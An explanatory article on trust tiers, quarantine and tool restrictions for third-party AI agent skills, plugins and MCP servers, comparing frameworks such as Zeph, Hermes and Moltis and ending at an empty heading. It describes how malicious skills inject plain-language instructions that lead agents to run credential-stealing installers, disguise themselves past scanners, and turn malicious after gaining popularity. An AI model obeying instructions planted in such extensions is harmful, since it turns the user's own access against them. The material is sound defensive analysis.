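# Trust tiers and tool restrictions for untrusted AI agent extensions

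## Background: what agent extensions are and why they inherit the agent's powers

Trust tiers limit what an AI agent can do while it uses an extension, or add-on, from an unknown author. An AI agent is software that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT) directs to take actions in other systems on a person's behalf, such as sorting email or installing a program. People give their agents new abilities by adding extensions from public marketplaces, much as they add apps to a phone. By default, an extension can use whatever the agent can reach, which is often everything the user can reach, including files, passwords, email and company systems. Some developers therefore sort extensions into trust tiers and block the most dangerous operations while a low-tier extension is active.

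A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a surrounding program called the agent framework offers it tools, which are operations such as reading a file, fetching a web page or running a shell command. A shell lets people control an operating system by typing commands, so a shell tool can do nearly anything the user could do at the keyboard. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The framework then carries out the operation and adds the result to the model's input. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, works this way on the user's own computer. Unless the user isolates it, a mistake or an attack can affect the entire system, as the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) warned in *From Automation to Infection*.

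Most of the evidence about untrusted extensions concerns skills. A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, that the model reads and follows, and often some scripts. A skill for making slide decks might contain two pages of advice on layout and a script that exports the result. A plugin is an installable package of code that the framework loads, and it sometimes includes skills and settings. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to outside data and software.

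Some extensions are easier to monitor than others. Calls to an MCP server are structured, so defenders can log them and match them to known actions. A skill is text that enters the model's reasoning, and its effect depends on the rest of the conversation. The company Noma Security draws this contrast in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. However, MCP servers also describe their tools in ordinary language, which agents may treat as instructions, as Koc, Erichsen and colleagues point out in *ClawHub Security Signals*.

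### From a request to a shell command

Suppose an OpenClaw user who has installed a skill for looking up stock prices asks, "How did my shares do this week?" Roughly the following happens.

1. The framework gives the model the user's request, a list of the available tools and a short description of each installed skill.
2. The model picks out the stock-price skill because its description fits the request.
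3. The full text of SKILL.md goes into the model's context window, which is the text the model has in front of it as it works.
4. SKILL.md includes a setup step: run a script that installs a helper program for fetching prices. The model treats this as part of the job and writes a tool call for the shell, with the command that starts the script.
5. The framework compares the call with the permission policy, meaning the user's own rules about which calls to allow, refuse or ask about. If no rule stands in the way, the framework passes the command to the operating system, which runs it under the user's account.
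6. The script's output goes back into the context window. The model makes whatever further calls it needs and writes an answer about the shares.

The user never mentioned a shell and may not know that the skill needed one. An honest skill and a malicious one can go through the same steps and differ only in what the script does.

VirusTotal found an example on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. A skill called "Yahoo Finance" contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it, but its instructions required an outside download during setup. On Windows, the download was a program inside a password-protected ZIP file. On a Mac, it was a disguised script that fetched Atomic Stealer, malware that collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The instructions addressed the human user, but an agent with a shell tool can carry out such a step itself. Other skills in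 the same wave directed the agent to do so, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

### Why an extension needs no exploit

Malware often depends on an exploit, which uses a software flaw to gain unauthorized access. A malicious skill does not need one because the agent is already logged in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the problem to the lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority, which allows a skill to act through the agent's authenticated sessions. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), installing a skill adds no privileges to the session, but it gives the skill lasting authority to direct the agent without a confirmation for each action.

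In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority ends up using it on behalf of someone who has none. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user without that permission named a billing file in that directory as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

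In the stock-price example, the agent is the deputy, and the skill's author plays the role of Hardy's user. The operating system runs the command because it comes from the user's account, which is allowed to run commands. It cannot detect that the command originated in a stranger's text file. The agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler was. Hardy's user had to supply an input that the compiler would mishandle, while a skill's author can write instructions in plain English and hope that the model treats them as routine work.

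An attacker who controls an extension needs to control very little else. In *AgentTrap*, a test of how agents behave with malicious skills installed, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls the skill package but has no influence over the user's request, the model's provider or the framework. They also stress that the danger depends on where the skill runs. The same skill might have access to cloud credentials and an open browser session on one computer but only a read-only folder on another, so it is hard to judge an extension's power by examining the extension alone.

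The security company Ox Security also found that attackers preferred persuasion to code in its survey of open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26% of the agent skills Ox flagged contained prompt injection (text meant to steer a model against its user's wishes) or tool poisoning (misleading tool descriptions that do the same), and none relied on code that runs during installation. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," said Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, the company's research lead.

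Skills are not generally limited to the tools they declare, as a phone user might expect them to be. The skill format has an optional field in which an author can list tools, but listing a tool only pre-approves it. In at least one major agent, Pandey and colleagues note, the list removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves all other tools available. They examined 6,309 marketplace listings and could parse the relevant part of the file in 6,061 of them. Only 770 declared any tools, and 457 of those understated what their contents could do. Half of all the listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could access credentials.

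### How many extensions are malicious

The best-known campaign came to light in early February 2026. The security company Koi (2026) audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of these, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer on Macs, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, and Koi named this group ClawHavoc. By February 16 the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, attributes 1,184 packages to ClawHavoc, about a fifth of the skills then on the marketplace. The totals probably differ because ClawHub was growing daily and researchers defined the campaign differently. A few publishers accounted for many of the malicious skills, and VirusTotal tied 314 of them to a single account.

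OpenClaw responded by scanning every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal's software and blocking those it judged malicious, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The attacks continued, and in November the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that posed as utilities and delivered data stealers, trojans and cryptocurrency miners (Help Net Security, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026).

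The problem extends beyond OpenClaw. The TrojanPony campaign offered "enhanced" copies of popular skills and plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The copies kept the original features, so users had little reason to suspect them. Researchers had linked the campaign to 487 code repositories by November 26, according to *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes other attackers who published harmless clones and added the malicious part only after people had installed them.

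Of 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal, the service judged 6,637 (more than 18%) malicious, according to its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Submissions may not resemble what a marketplace offers, however. The more durable finding is that 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code. Their payload was plain-language instructions in the documentation, so a check that looks only for bad code would miss most of them.

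The best recent estimate of the share of malicious skills on public marketplaces comes from Pandey and colleagues, who judged 206 of 6,309 listings malicious (3.3%) and another 132 suspicious (2.1%). They scanned listings from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, between July 28 and August 25, 2026. A language model read every file in each skill and looked for signs of malicious intent. The researchers also had an agent run nearly all the skills in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach), and for most of them a different model assessed the record of the run. They counted a threat score of 0.70 or more as malicious and a score from 0.50 up to 0.70 as suspicious.

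The 3.3% figure is a rough estimate. The sample deliberately excluded the most popular skills and those nobody uses, so the figure is not a rate for either marketplace as a whole. About a third of the listings with any threat signal were hacking tools published as skills, which have legitimate uses and need not harm the person who installs them. The researchers had not finished checking the flagged listings by hand and gave no estimate of false alarms. They read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threats, but that result is statistically consistent with a miss rate as high as about 2%, or some 125 of the 5,971 skills that passed.

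Broader counts give much lower rates. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot of ClawHub from May 31, 2026, the marketplace's own automated review had labeled 0.3% of 67,453 skills malicious. (By coincidence, that is also 206 skills.) The security company ESET found over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, again about 0.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). Between March and May, ESET's count of malicious skills rose fivefold, but the number of skills it scanned rose fifteenfold, so the share fell.

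Much of the gap comes from differences in what each group counted as malicious. ClawHub's review labeled a further 37.8% of skills suspicious, a category that includes unclear disclosure and overly broad authority as well as possible abuse, and Koc and colleagues decline to treat the labels as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. Most of the skills labeled malicious were also detected by VirusTotal's antivirus engines, which mainly inspect bundled files, so labels that rely on such evidence may well undercount attacks written in prose. A few malicious skills per hundred is a reasonable working figure for a typical marketplace, but the true number depends heavily on the marketplace and the definition.

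Extensions can also be dangerous without being malicious. Unit 42 compared skills' declared behavior with their actual behavior and attributed 81.1% of the mismatches to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. Pandey and colleagues found 1,306 skills that showed no sign of malice but had enough reach to rank in the top two exposure bands, compared with 315 skills in those bands that they had flagged as threats. A carelessly written skill with access to a shell and a password file can do real harm, and screening for malicious intent will not catch it.

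### Sorting extensions by trust

Trust tiers limit what an extension can cause an agent to do, whether the extension is hostile or careless. The framework assigns each extension a named level based on its provenance (its author, source and exact version) and on what someone has checked. An extension with little evidence that it is trustworthy goes into quarantine, a tier in which the user can work with it but the framework withholds the dangerous tools. The stock-price skill could still supply its instructions, and the model might still write the shell call, but the framework would block it, however convincing the model had found the setup step. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, called for related protections at the marketplace level in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (2026), including verified publishers and a limited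 mode by default for sensitive actions. If a review or better evidence of its origin later justifies more trust, the extension can move to a higher tier, a step known as promotion, and regain some of the withheld tools.

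## How an extension is given its trust tier

A framework has to assign an extension's first tier before there is any record of how the extension behaves in use. It can base the tier on where the extension came from, who published it, what a security scan found and whether a person has reviewed it. This evidence often conflicts. A scan may find nothing wrong with a skill from an anonymous account but flag a skill from a large company. Frameworks differ largely in which evidence can raise a tier and which can only lower it.

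Extensions provide little information for choosing a trust tier. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) examined the main formats as of February 2026. OpenClaw's marketplace let authors publish without a review, a signature or a statement of what the skill needed to do. Anthropic curated and moderated the skills in its own repository, but no formal model limited what a skill could do once it ran. An MCP server describes the inputs and outputs of its tools but not the permissions it needs, so a server with a file search tool may also run shell commands.

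### Where the extension came from

The agent framework Zeph gives every skill one of four tiers, which decides what tools the agent can use while the skill is active. Zeph's *Skill Trust Levels*, a page of the framework's documentation, lists them:

- Trusted: skills that come with Zeph or that the user has audited. They have full access to tools.
- Verified: skills whose text matches a hash that Zeph has on record. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.) These skills also have full access.
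- Quarantined: newly imported skills, and skills whose text no longer matches the hash. Zeph withholds the dangerous tools.
- Blocked: skills that the user has disabled. Zeph rejects every tool call.

The starting tier depends on the source. A "local" skill, which comes with the program or sits in a folder the user has configured, starts as trusted. A "hub" skill, which the user installed from a web address, and a "file" skill, which the user imported from elsewhere on the computer, normally start in quarantine. Users can change these defaults.

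Trusted and verified skills can use the same tools, but Zeph handles their text differently. It neutralizes certain markup in every skill below the trusted tier so that the skill's text cannot pass for part of the framework's instructions. A verified skill may still be malicious, because a matching hash shows only that the file is the one Zeph recorded.

Assigning trust by location can also produce the wrong tier. Under Zeph's definition, a skill that a user downloads by hand and copies into a configured folder would count as local and start as trusted, even if a stranger wrote it.

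### Who published it

Some systems rank publishers. Netresearch makes nr-llm, an add-on that connects the website software TYPO3 to language models. Its *ADR-061* (2026), a record of a design decision, defines four trust levels for skill sources: untrusted, community, verified and first-party. Each skill takes the level of its source, and nr-llm treats any level it does not recognize as untrusted. An administrator can set a minimum level, and skills below it never reach the model.

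The default minimum in nr-llm is "untrusted", so the trust levels exclude nothing until an administrator raises it. Until then, the main restriction is a separate rule that skills from repositories and marketplaces arrive disabled and an administrator has to enable them. "Verified" describes the publisher in nr-llm, whereas in Zeph it describes the file.

A publisher's name is useful evidence only if others cannot impersonate the publisher. Hermes Agent, a framework from the AI company Nous Research, gives a "trusted" level to skills from four code repositories, owned by OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. *Skills Guard*, the Hermes source file that assigns the levels, compares the repository's full name, so a repository whose name only starts the same way does not qualify. If a user finds one of Anthropic's skills through the public directory skills.sh, the skill keeps the trusted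 level because Hermes still identifies the original repository.

A company that wants its internal skills to count as trusted has to get this list changed in Hermes' code, according to Nous Research's current user documentation, *Skills System*. Until then, Hermes treats them like skills from any unknown source on the internet.

### What a scan found

Hermes decides how to treat a skill based on its source and the result of a scan. Before installing a skill from an online source, it searches the files for more than a hundred suspicious patterns, such as commands that download a program and immediately run it, or text meant to make the model ignore its earlier instructions. Each pattern has a severity, and the worst finding determines the verdict. A critical finding makes it "dangerous", a high-severity finding makes it "caution", and anything milder counts as "safe". Hermes then looks up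 the decision for that source and verdict in a fixed table, shown here as of July 2026.

| Source of the skill | Safe | Caution | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted repository | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Community (everyone else) | Allow | Block, but the user can override | Block |
| Written by the agent itself | Allow | Allow | Ask |

Nous Research's current documentation agrees with the table on outside skills. It adds an "official" level for optional skills that the company maintains, which Hermes treats as built in. Users can force the installation of a community skill they have reviewed despite a "caution" verdict, but they can't force the installation of any community or trusted skill with a "dangerous" verdict.

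Hermes therefore accepts a moderately bad scan if the skill comes from a good source, and accepts a skill from anyone if the scan is clean. The trust level matters less after installation. Nous Research's *Creating Skills* describes one lasting restriction. If the user has turned the feature on, Hermes can run short shell commands embedded in SKILL.md before the model reads the text, but it never does so for community skills. Users can also mark an MCP server as untrusted, which adds a prompt before calls that write data. In general, though, the Hermes level determines whether a skill is installed, while Zeph's tier determines what the agent can do with the skill after installation. Hermes will install a malicious skill from a community source if its scan is clean, whereas Zeph will start the same skill in quarantine.

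Hermes is stricter about skills that come inside a code project. It ignores them until the user declares the project trusted. It then scans each skill and hides any that the scan rates dangerous, even though the user has trusted the project.

Hermes can also write new skills for itself (last row of the table), for example from a web page that the user asks it to learn from. It treats these skills as the agent's own work and does not scan them by default. Text from a stranger's page could therefore get a more permissive trust level than if the user had installed it directly as a skill. Zeph avoids a similar problem by excluding skills below the verified tier from its self-learning feature, so the model does not produce "improved" versions of untrusted text.

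### How reliable the scans are

False alarms are common because honest skills do many of the things that malicious ones do. The stock-price skill's script, for example, might read the user's key for a price service from the computer's settings. Under the July rules in Hermes, a common way of doing this in Python is a critical finding, so the verdict is "dangerous" and the user cannot override it. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a paper about a library of skills for researchers, describes the same problem in another set of scan results. It classes alarms about a skill that reads its own key and calls its own service as a systematic false positive, although one finding from a related rule turned out to be genuine.

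*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) traces other false alarms to rules that match words regardless of context. One scanner flagged a standard Python function for preparing text searches as code injection because its name contains the word "compile". It also flagged dummy passwords in test files as real leaks. Even if the scanner had caught every malicious skill, at most 1.1% of its alarms would have been correct.

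*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested existing scanners on 80 malicious skills and 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. With a small language model added, it flagged 40 benign skills and caught a smaller share of the malicious ones. Another scanner caught only 26 of the 80 malicious skills.

Such error rates matter more on a real marketplace, where most skills are harmless. Suppose 33 skills in every 1,000 are malicious, in line with the estimate by Pandey and colleagues. If Cisco's scanner performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 30 of those and about 530 harmless skills. Only one in 19 flagged skills would be malicious.

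Scanners also disagree with one another. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares the three whose results ClawHub displays: one that uses a language model, one that matches patterns in files, and VirusTotal. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered by June 2026, at least one scanner flagged 24,148. All three flagged only 446 of those. Koc and colleagues found much the same in their May snapshot, where 81.9% of the flags came from a single scanner.

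To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with experience in software security judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers flagged a skill if they saw a definite reason for a human to look closer, which is a lower bar than malice. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern matcher 22%. The reviewers also flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills that had not changed since March, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace, but they suggest that clean results from every scanner are fairly weak evidence that a skill needs no closer look.

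All of these tests used skills as published, but attackers can also disguise a skill to get past the scanners. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built a system called SkillCloak to measure the effect, and tried it on 1,613 real malicious skills that at least one detector had already flagged. The disguised skills still worked, and according to Help Net Security, one form of disguise got past every scanner more than 90% of the time. Another got past most pattern-matching scanners more than 80% of the time, and past a scanner that also uses a language model 96% of the time. The best pattern matcher caught about 99% of the skills before they were disguised and about 10% afterward.

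Running a skill in a sandbox and watching what it does is harder to evade. SkillDetonate, a tool from the same researchers that does this, caught 87% of real malicious skills, and disguises made little difference. In a separate test on artificial attacks, its false-alarm rate was around 2%. Each skill takes about two and a half minutes, so testing all 65,000 of ClawHub's listings would take roughly 113 days on one machine, or about a day on a hundred machines. The tool can only observe what the agent does during the test, so it misses an attack if the agent skips the relevant instruction.

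Bhardwaj reports better results for SkillFortify, a scanner that checks whether a skill can exceed its declared powers. It raised no false alarms on 540 skills, half of them malicious, and its scores imply that it caught about 93% of the malicious ones. But the attack patterns it looks for come from two of the collections that supplied the test skills, which makes the test easier than a real marketplace would be. SkillFortify's guarantees also cover only code, commands and settings, not plain-language instructions, which carried the attack in most of the malicious skills that VirusTotal examined.

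A scan is therefore much safer as a reason to lower a tier than as a reason to raise one. Quarantining an honest skill after a false alarm inconveniences the user until someone reviews it, but giving a skill full access after missing an attack may let the attacker get the user's passwords. Netresearch applies a version of this idea in nr-llm, which automatically disables a skill only for near-certain signs of manipulation, such as an instruction to override earlier instructions. It only notes weaker signs for a reviewer, because ordinary prose triggers them too often. Netresearch also points out that most of the skills concerned arrive disabled anyway.

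### Whether a person has reviewed it

In the agent framework Moltis, a marketplace skill moves through three steps, which Moltis' *Third-Party Skills Security* calls installed, trusted and enabled. "Installed" means only that the files are on the computer. The user makes the skill trusted by marking it as reviewed, and Moltis lets them enable it for the agent only after that. Moltis also records the skill's exact version, so it can withdraw trust if the files change.

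This requires the user to make a decision after downloading a skill and before using it. However, Moltis cannot detect whether the user read anything before marking the skill or just clicked through the steps in a hurry. Even a careful reviewer benefits from a scan, because an attacker can use invisible characters to hide text from human readers. Hermes' scanner searches for these characters.

Few users can rely on others to have checked a skill's files. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June had no stars or comments. Of the skills whose text they could analyze, 85% contained signs of powerful operations such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. Even a star is weak evidence, since it does not show that anyone inspected the files.

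One advantage of human review over the other kinds of evidence is that a framework can keep the model from controlling the decision. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for agents that work across a company, stores a trust level with each skill and prevents any language model from changing it. An automatic controller can lower the level after a serious failure, but only a person can raise it.

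### Tiers based on access

The systems above mostly start from evidence about the extension. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on skills, start from what the agent can do with the skill and propose four tiers:

1. The agent sees only the skill's name and description.
2. The agent also reads the skill's instructions.
3. The skill can lead to actions, but a user approves each one or the actions run in a restricted sandbox.
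4. The skill can lead to actions without individual approval, within limits set in advance.

Untrusted skills would start at tier 1 and need evidence of their provenance to move up. The framework would have to control every tier change, because a skill's description might contain text meant to persuade the agent to load the skill at a higher tier.

The boundary between tiers 2 and 3 is the weak point, because the instructions a model reads enter the same context window in which it decides what to do next. If the model can call tools at that moment, text that it was only supposed to read can lead it to act. Jiang and colleagues warn that tier 2 then turns into tier 3 in practice. Tier 2 isolates a skill only if the framework enforces a read-only mode while the instructions load and requires separate approval for tool calls. The result could be worse than they suggest, since tier 3 at least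 includes an approval or a sandbox. A framework that has neither would effectively be giving the skill tier 4.

This is why quarantine in a system like Zeph restricts tools instead of only labeling the skill as text to read. Tier 1 would be safer, but it would show the agent that a stock-price skill exists without showing how to use it.

### Trust scores

Fixed tiers treat very different extensions alike. A skill from a respected developer with thousands of users may sit in the same "community" level as one that an anonymous account uploaded an hour ago. Bhardwaj proposes a trust score to separate them. Four signals each run from 0 to 1:

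- provenance, from an unsigned skill by an anonymous author (0) to one that a known organization has signed, with a reproducible build (1)
- behavior, from a critical violation in the scan (0) to no findings (1)
- community, from no usage (0) to wide adoption without reported problems (1)
- history, from past security incidents (0) to a clean record (1)

The default formula gives more weight to the first two:

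score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behavior + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

A skill that scores below 0.25 is at level L0 ("unsigned"). Level L1 ("signed") starts at 0.25, L2 ("community verified") at 0.50, and L3 ("formally verified") at 0.75.

| Skill | Provenance | Behavior | Community | History | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, anonymous author, clean scan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | L2 |
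| New, signed by a known company, clean scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | L3 |
| Popular, signed, critical violation in the scan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | L2 |

The first result is hard to defend. A skill that nobody has signed or used comes out as "community verified" because the formula gives it credit twice for having no known problems. Bhardwaj describes newly discovered anonymous skills as L0, but the formula rates them higher. Any attacker with a new account and a well-disguised skill would start with the same 0.50. The third skill shows a more general weakness of adding signals together, because a good reputation can make up for a critical violation. Hermes' table prevents this, since a dangerous verdict blocks even a skill from a trusted repository.

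Some rules make the score more conservative. A skill without any evidence of provenance can score at most 0.70, so it never reaches the top level. If a skill depends on other skills, its score is multiplied by the lowest score among them. For example, the company's skill would fall from 0.80 to 0.40, and to L1, if it depended on a skill scoring 0.50. The score also decays while a skill goes without updates, halving about every 69 days at the default rate. This last rule is debatable because a skill with a perfect score would drop out of the top level after 29 days, even if it was finished and needed no changes. An update would restore its score, although updates are one way attackers have slipped in malicious content.

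Bhardwaj also proves that additional positive evidence never lowers a score. This gives honest authors a reason to sign their work and fix problems, but the proof applies to fake evidence too. Jiang and colleagues describe a skill called "What Would Elon Do" that had nine vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and became ClawHub's most downloaded skill with the help of 4,000 faked downloads.

Popularity may be a poor signal even when nobody is cheating. Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads, stars and similar features were associated with a skill still being listed a few weeks later. The association with downloads reversed between the earlier and later sets of listings, and none of the seven features they tested held up across all their checks. Staying listed doesn't mean a skill is safe, but the result is a reason not to build such numbers into a permanent formula. They argue that a single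 trust score loses the differences between kinds of evidence, because a skill can have complete records without having been reviewed, and scanners can agree and still be wrong.

Fixed levels seem a better basis for permissions than scores. A framework has to allow or refuse each tool call, so a score needs cutoffs anyway, and few users could explain why 0.49 and 0.51 should lead to different permissions. With a table like Hermes', anyone can look up which combination of source and verdict led to a decision, and a single serious finding can act as a veto. Scores are more useful for deciding which of several thousand skills a reviewer should read first, because a mistake there wastes time but doesn't give a skill shell access.

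### Whether origin says anything about behavior

The main objection to source-based tiers is that they depend on an extension's background rather than its behavior. Well-known publishers write careless code, and Unit 42 attributed most mismatches between skills' declared and actual behavior to developer oversight. A signature can show who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but as Xiong and Zhang note, it does not certify that the file is safe.

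Still, origin carries some information. According to Jiang and colleagues, one of the 12 publisher accounts in the ClawHavoc campaign was responsible for 677 of the 1,184 malicious packages. Anyone who had identified that account could have distrusted more than half of the campaign's skills without opening them. Origin can also clear a skill of suspicion. *Context Matters* (2026) argues for analyzing a skill together with its code repository, since a command that looks alarming in isolation may make sense as part of a larger project. *Scientific Agent Skills* cites a large survey in which checking flagged skills against their repositories removed the great majority of suspicions.

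A trusted origin is also harder to fake than a clean scan result. SkillCloak's results suggest that an attacker can often evade a scanner by changing the skill's files, which the attacker fully controls. To get the trusted level in Hermes, the attacker would have to break into one of the four listed repositories or get a malicious skill past its maintainers. Blocking publishers with bad records offers less protection, because a banned publisher can open a new account. This favors keeping a short list of trusted sources and quarantining everyone else by default over keeping a long list of distrusted sources.

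The objection is strongest against systems that treat a good origin as sufficient grounds for trust. Zeph gives local skills full access to tools without any further evidence, and Hermes allows built-in skills regardless of what the scan finds. The objection is much weaker against quarantine, which withholds the same tools whether a skill's unknown author is malicious or just new to publishing, and so doesn't depend on predicting how the skill will behave.

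## Keeping a tier accurate after installation

A trust tier is a judgment about one version of an extension. If a user reads every file in the stock-price skill and marks it as trusted, that review does not cover the files the skill's author publishes next month. The skill keeps its name, publisher and download count when its contents change, so a framework that tied the tier to the name alone would give full access to text and code that nobody has checked.

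*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm that an unnoticed change to an installed skill can cause. The researchers installed skills, replaced the stored code and had language models use both versions for the same tasks. In 161 of 231 comparisons, the altered version caused harm that the original had not. The models could not see the source code, so an ordinary-looking call could run the altered version. The researchers designed the alterations to be harmful, so the result does not estimate how often real updates cause harm.

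### How Zeph detects a change

Zeph notices changes by comparing hashes of SKILL.md:

1. When Zeph loads a skill, it computes a hash of SKILL.md and stores it in a database with the skill's tier and source.
2. When Zeph reloads the skill, which it can do while running, it computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.
3. If the two differ, Zeph moves the skill to quarantine, or to another tier that the user has chosen for such cases.
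4. When a user asks to promote a skill to verified or trusted, Zeph recomputes the hash. If it doesn't match the stored one, Zeph refuses, and the skill stays in its current tier.

Step 3 demotes a trusted skill to quarantine whether the change is a malicious command or a corrected spelling mistake. Step 4 protects a user who reads a skill on Monday and promotes it on Tuesday, after someone has changed the file overnight.

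Zeph also monitors the results of recent tool calls, by default the last ten. If half of them fail or are blocked, it logs a warning, and at 80% it may automatically block further activity. This could expose a quarantined skill that keeps trying to use forbidden tools. It is less useful against a trusted skill that has received a malicious update, because its commands would succeed.

As documented, the hash covers only SKILL.md, which is its main limit. Suppose the stock-price skill's instructions include running a setup script, and the author later rewrites the script to steal passwords. SKILL.md is unchanged, so the hash still matches and the skill keeps its tier. The same happens if someone edits a web page that the instructions link to. Hashing every file in the folder would detect the changed script but not the changed web page.

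### Checking the whole package

Moltis tracks a skill's entire repository by recording its commit, a snapshot saved by the version-control system git. The commit's identifier depends on the contents of every file in it. If the copy on the user's computer moves to a different commit, Moltis disables all the skills from that repository and marks them as untrusted. The user has to trust a skill again before enabling it. This detects changes to scripts as well as instructions, but one edit anywhere in a large repository disables every skill in it.

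Comparing commits also misses some changes, because editing a file on disk does not create a new commit. If malware or the agent itself rewrote a script in place, the commit identifier would stay the same. Zeph would catch such an edit to SKILL.md, but not to the script. To catch both, a framework would have to hash the files it is about to use and compare the hashes with those of the reviewed version.

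For each skill from an online source, Hermes Agent records a hash of the complete package, including the supporting files that SKILL.md refers to. According to Nous Research, users can run one command to see which of these skills have changed at the source, another to install the new versions and a third to rescan all of these skills.

The skills inside a trusted code project may change whenever the user downloads the project's latest version, so Hermes rescans a project skill each time its content changes. It stores the scan results outside the project's folder, which should prevent a project from supplying its own clean result.

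Rescanning a changed skill is more convenient than automatically demoting it but offers weaker protection. Hermes keeps the skill available unless its scanner detects the danger, and attackers can often disguise a skill well enough to avoid detection. Zeph and Moltis withdraw trust whether or not they detect an attack, but their users have to review many harmless edits, and some will probably start approving them without looking.

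Those reviews could be quicker if reviewers knew what had changed. A hash shows only that two versions differ, so a renamed variable looks the same as an injected command. Liu, Wu and Li (2026), in *Per-Component Skill Identity*, propose a fingerprint that stays similar when a skill changes slightly, with separate parts for the instructions, the code and the declared tools. A reviewer could use it to find the approved version that a skill resembles and see which part has changed. It recognized 93% of artificially tampered skills as copies of known ones. However, only 3 of 44 malicious skills found in the wild resembled any benign skill, and the fingerprint was much worse at judging safety than a check of the skill's behavior. A framework could use the fingerprint to direct a review, but a close match is not a reason to keep a skill's tier.

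### Tools that change behind the same description

An MCP server can be harder to check than a skill. A framework can hash each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but the tool can start behaving differently while all of these stay the same. Keeping the server at one version is not always enough either. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the version numbers stayed the same, and three of those changes followed a reinstallation of the same version. Such a change may not be malicious, but the tool no longer behaves as it did when someone approved it.

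Chen and colleagues suggest recording a tool's responses to a set of test inputs while it is trusted. Later, the framework sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares its answers with the recorded ones. If a change affects one in 20 inputs, 64 random tests have about a 96% chance of including at least one affected input (1 − 0.95⁶⁴). In a test with an agent, this kind of check reduced the number of tasks corrupted by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16.

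The method works only if the test inputs expose the change. Two altered tools in the study gave the original answers to every recorded input, so they always passed. A tool that secretly copied the user's data elsewhere while returning its usual answers would pass too.

### The skills.sh campaign

Attackers can publish a harmless skill, let it gain a reputation, and then make it malicious. In July 2026 someone copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and offered them on the public directory skills.sh under a similar name. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the skills were harmless when their first installations appeared on July 5, but on July 11 the attacker added instructions that led agents to run a program for stealing passwords and other credentials. That day the skills were eighth on the site's trending list, and six of them had about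 46,600 installations in total.

By August 2 the counters showed more than 1.7 million installations, according to the security company Zenity. The counters do not track unique users and the total combines several related skills, so it is not a count of victims. The skills had been malicious for three weeks by then. The same attacker had published two ordinary software packages on PyPI, the main public directory for Python code, and researchers identified both as malicious within two hours.

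A version check would have detected the malicious update for users who installed a skill before July 11, because they started with a harmless version. Anyone who installed it later would have recorded the malicious version as the starting point, so every comparison after that would have matched. Starting new skills in quarantine protects these later users, provided that popularity alone is not enough for promotion.

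The attacker also put the harmful instructions in a secondary file about installation, which the agent would open only when needed. A hash of SKILL.md would not detect a change to such a file unless the attacker also edited SKILL.md, for instance to add a reference to the new file.

### The AIR test skill

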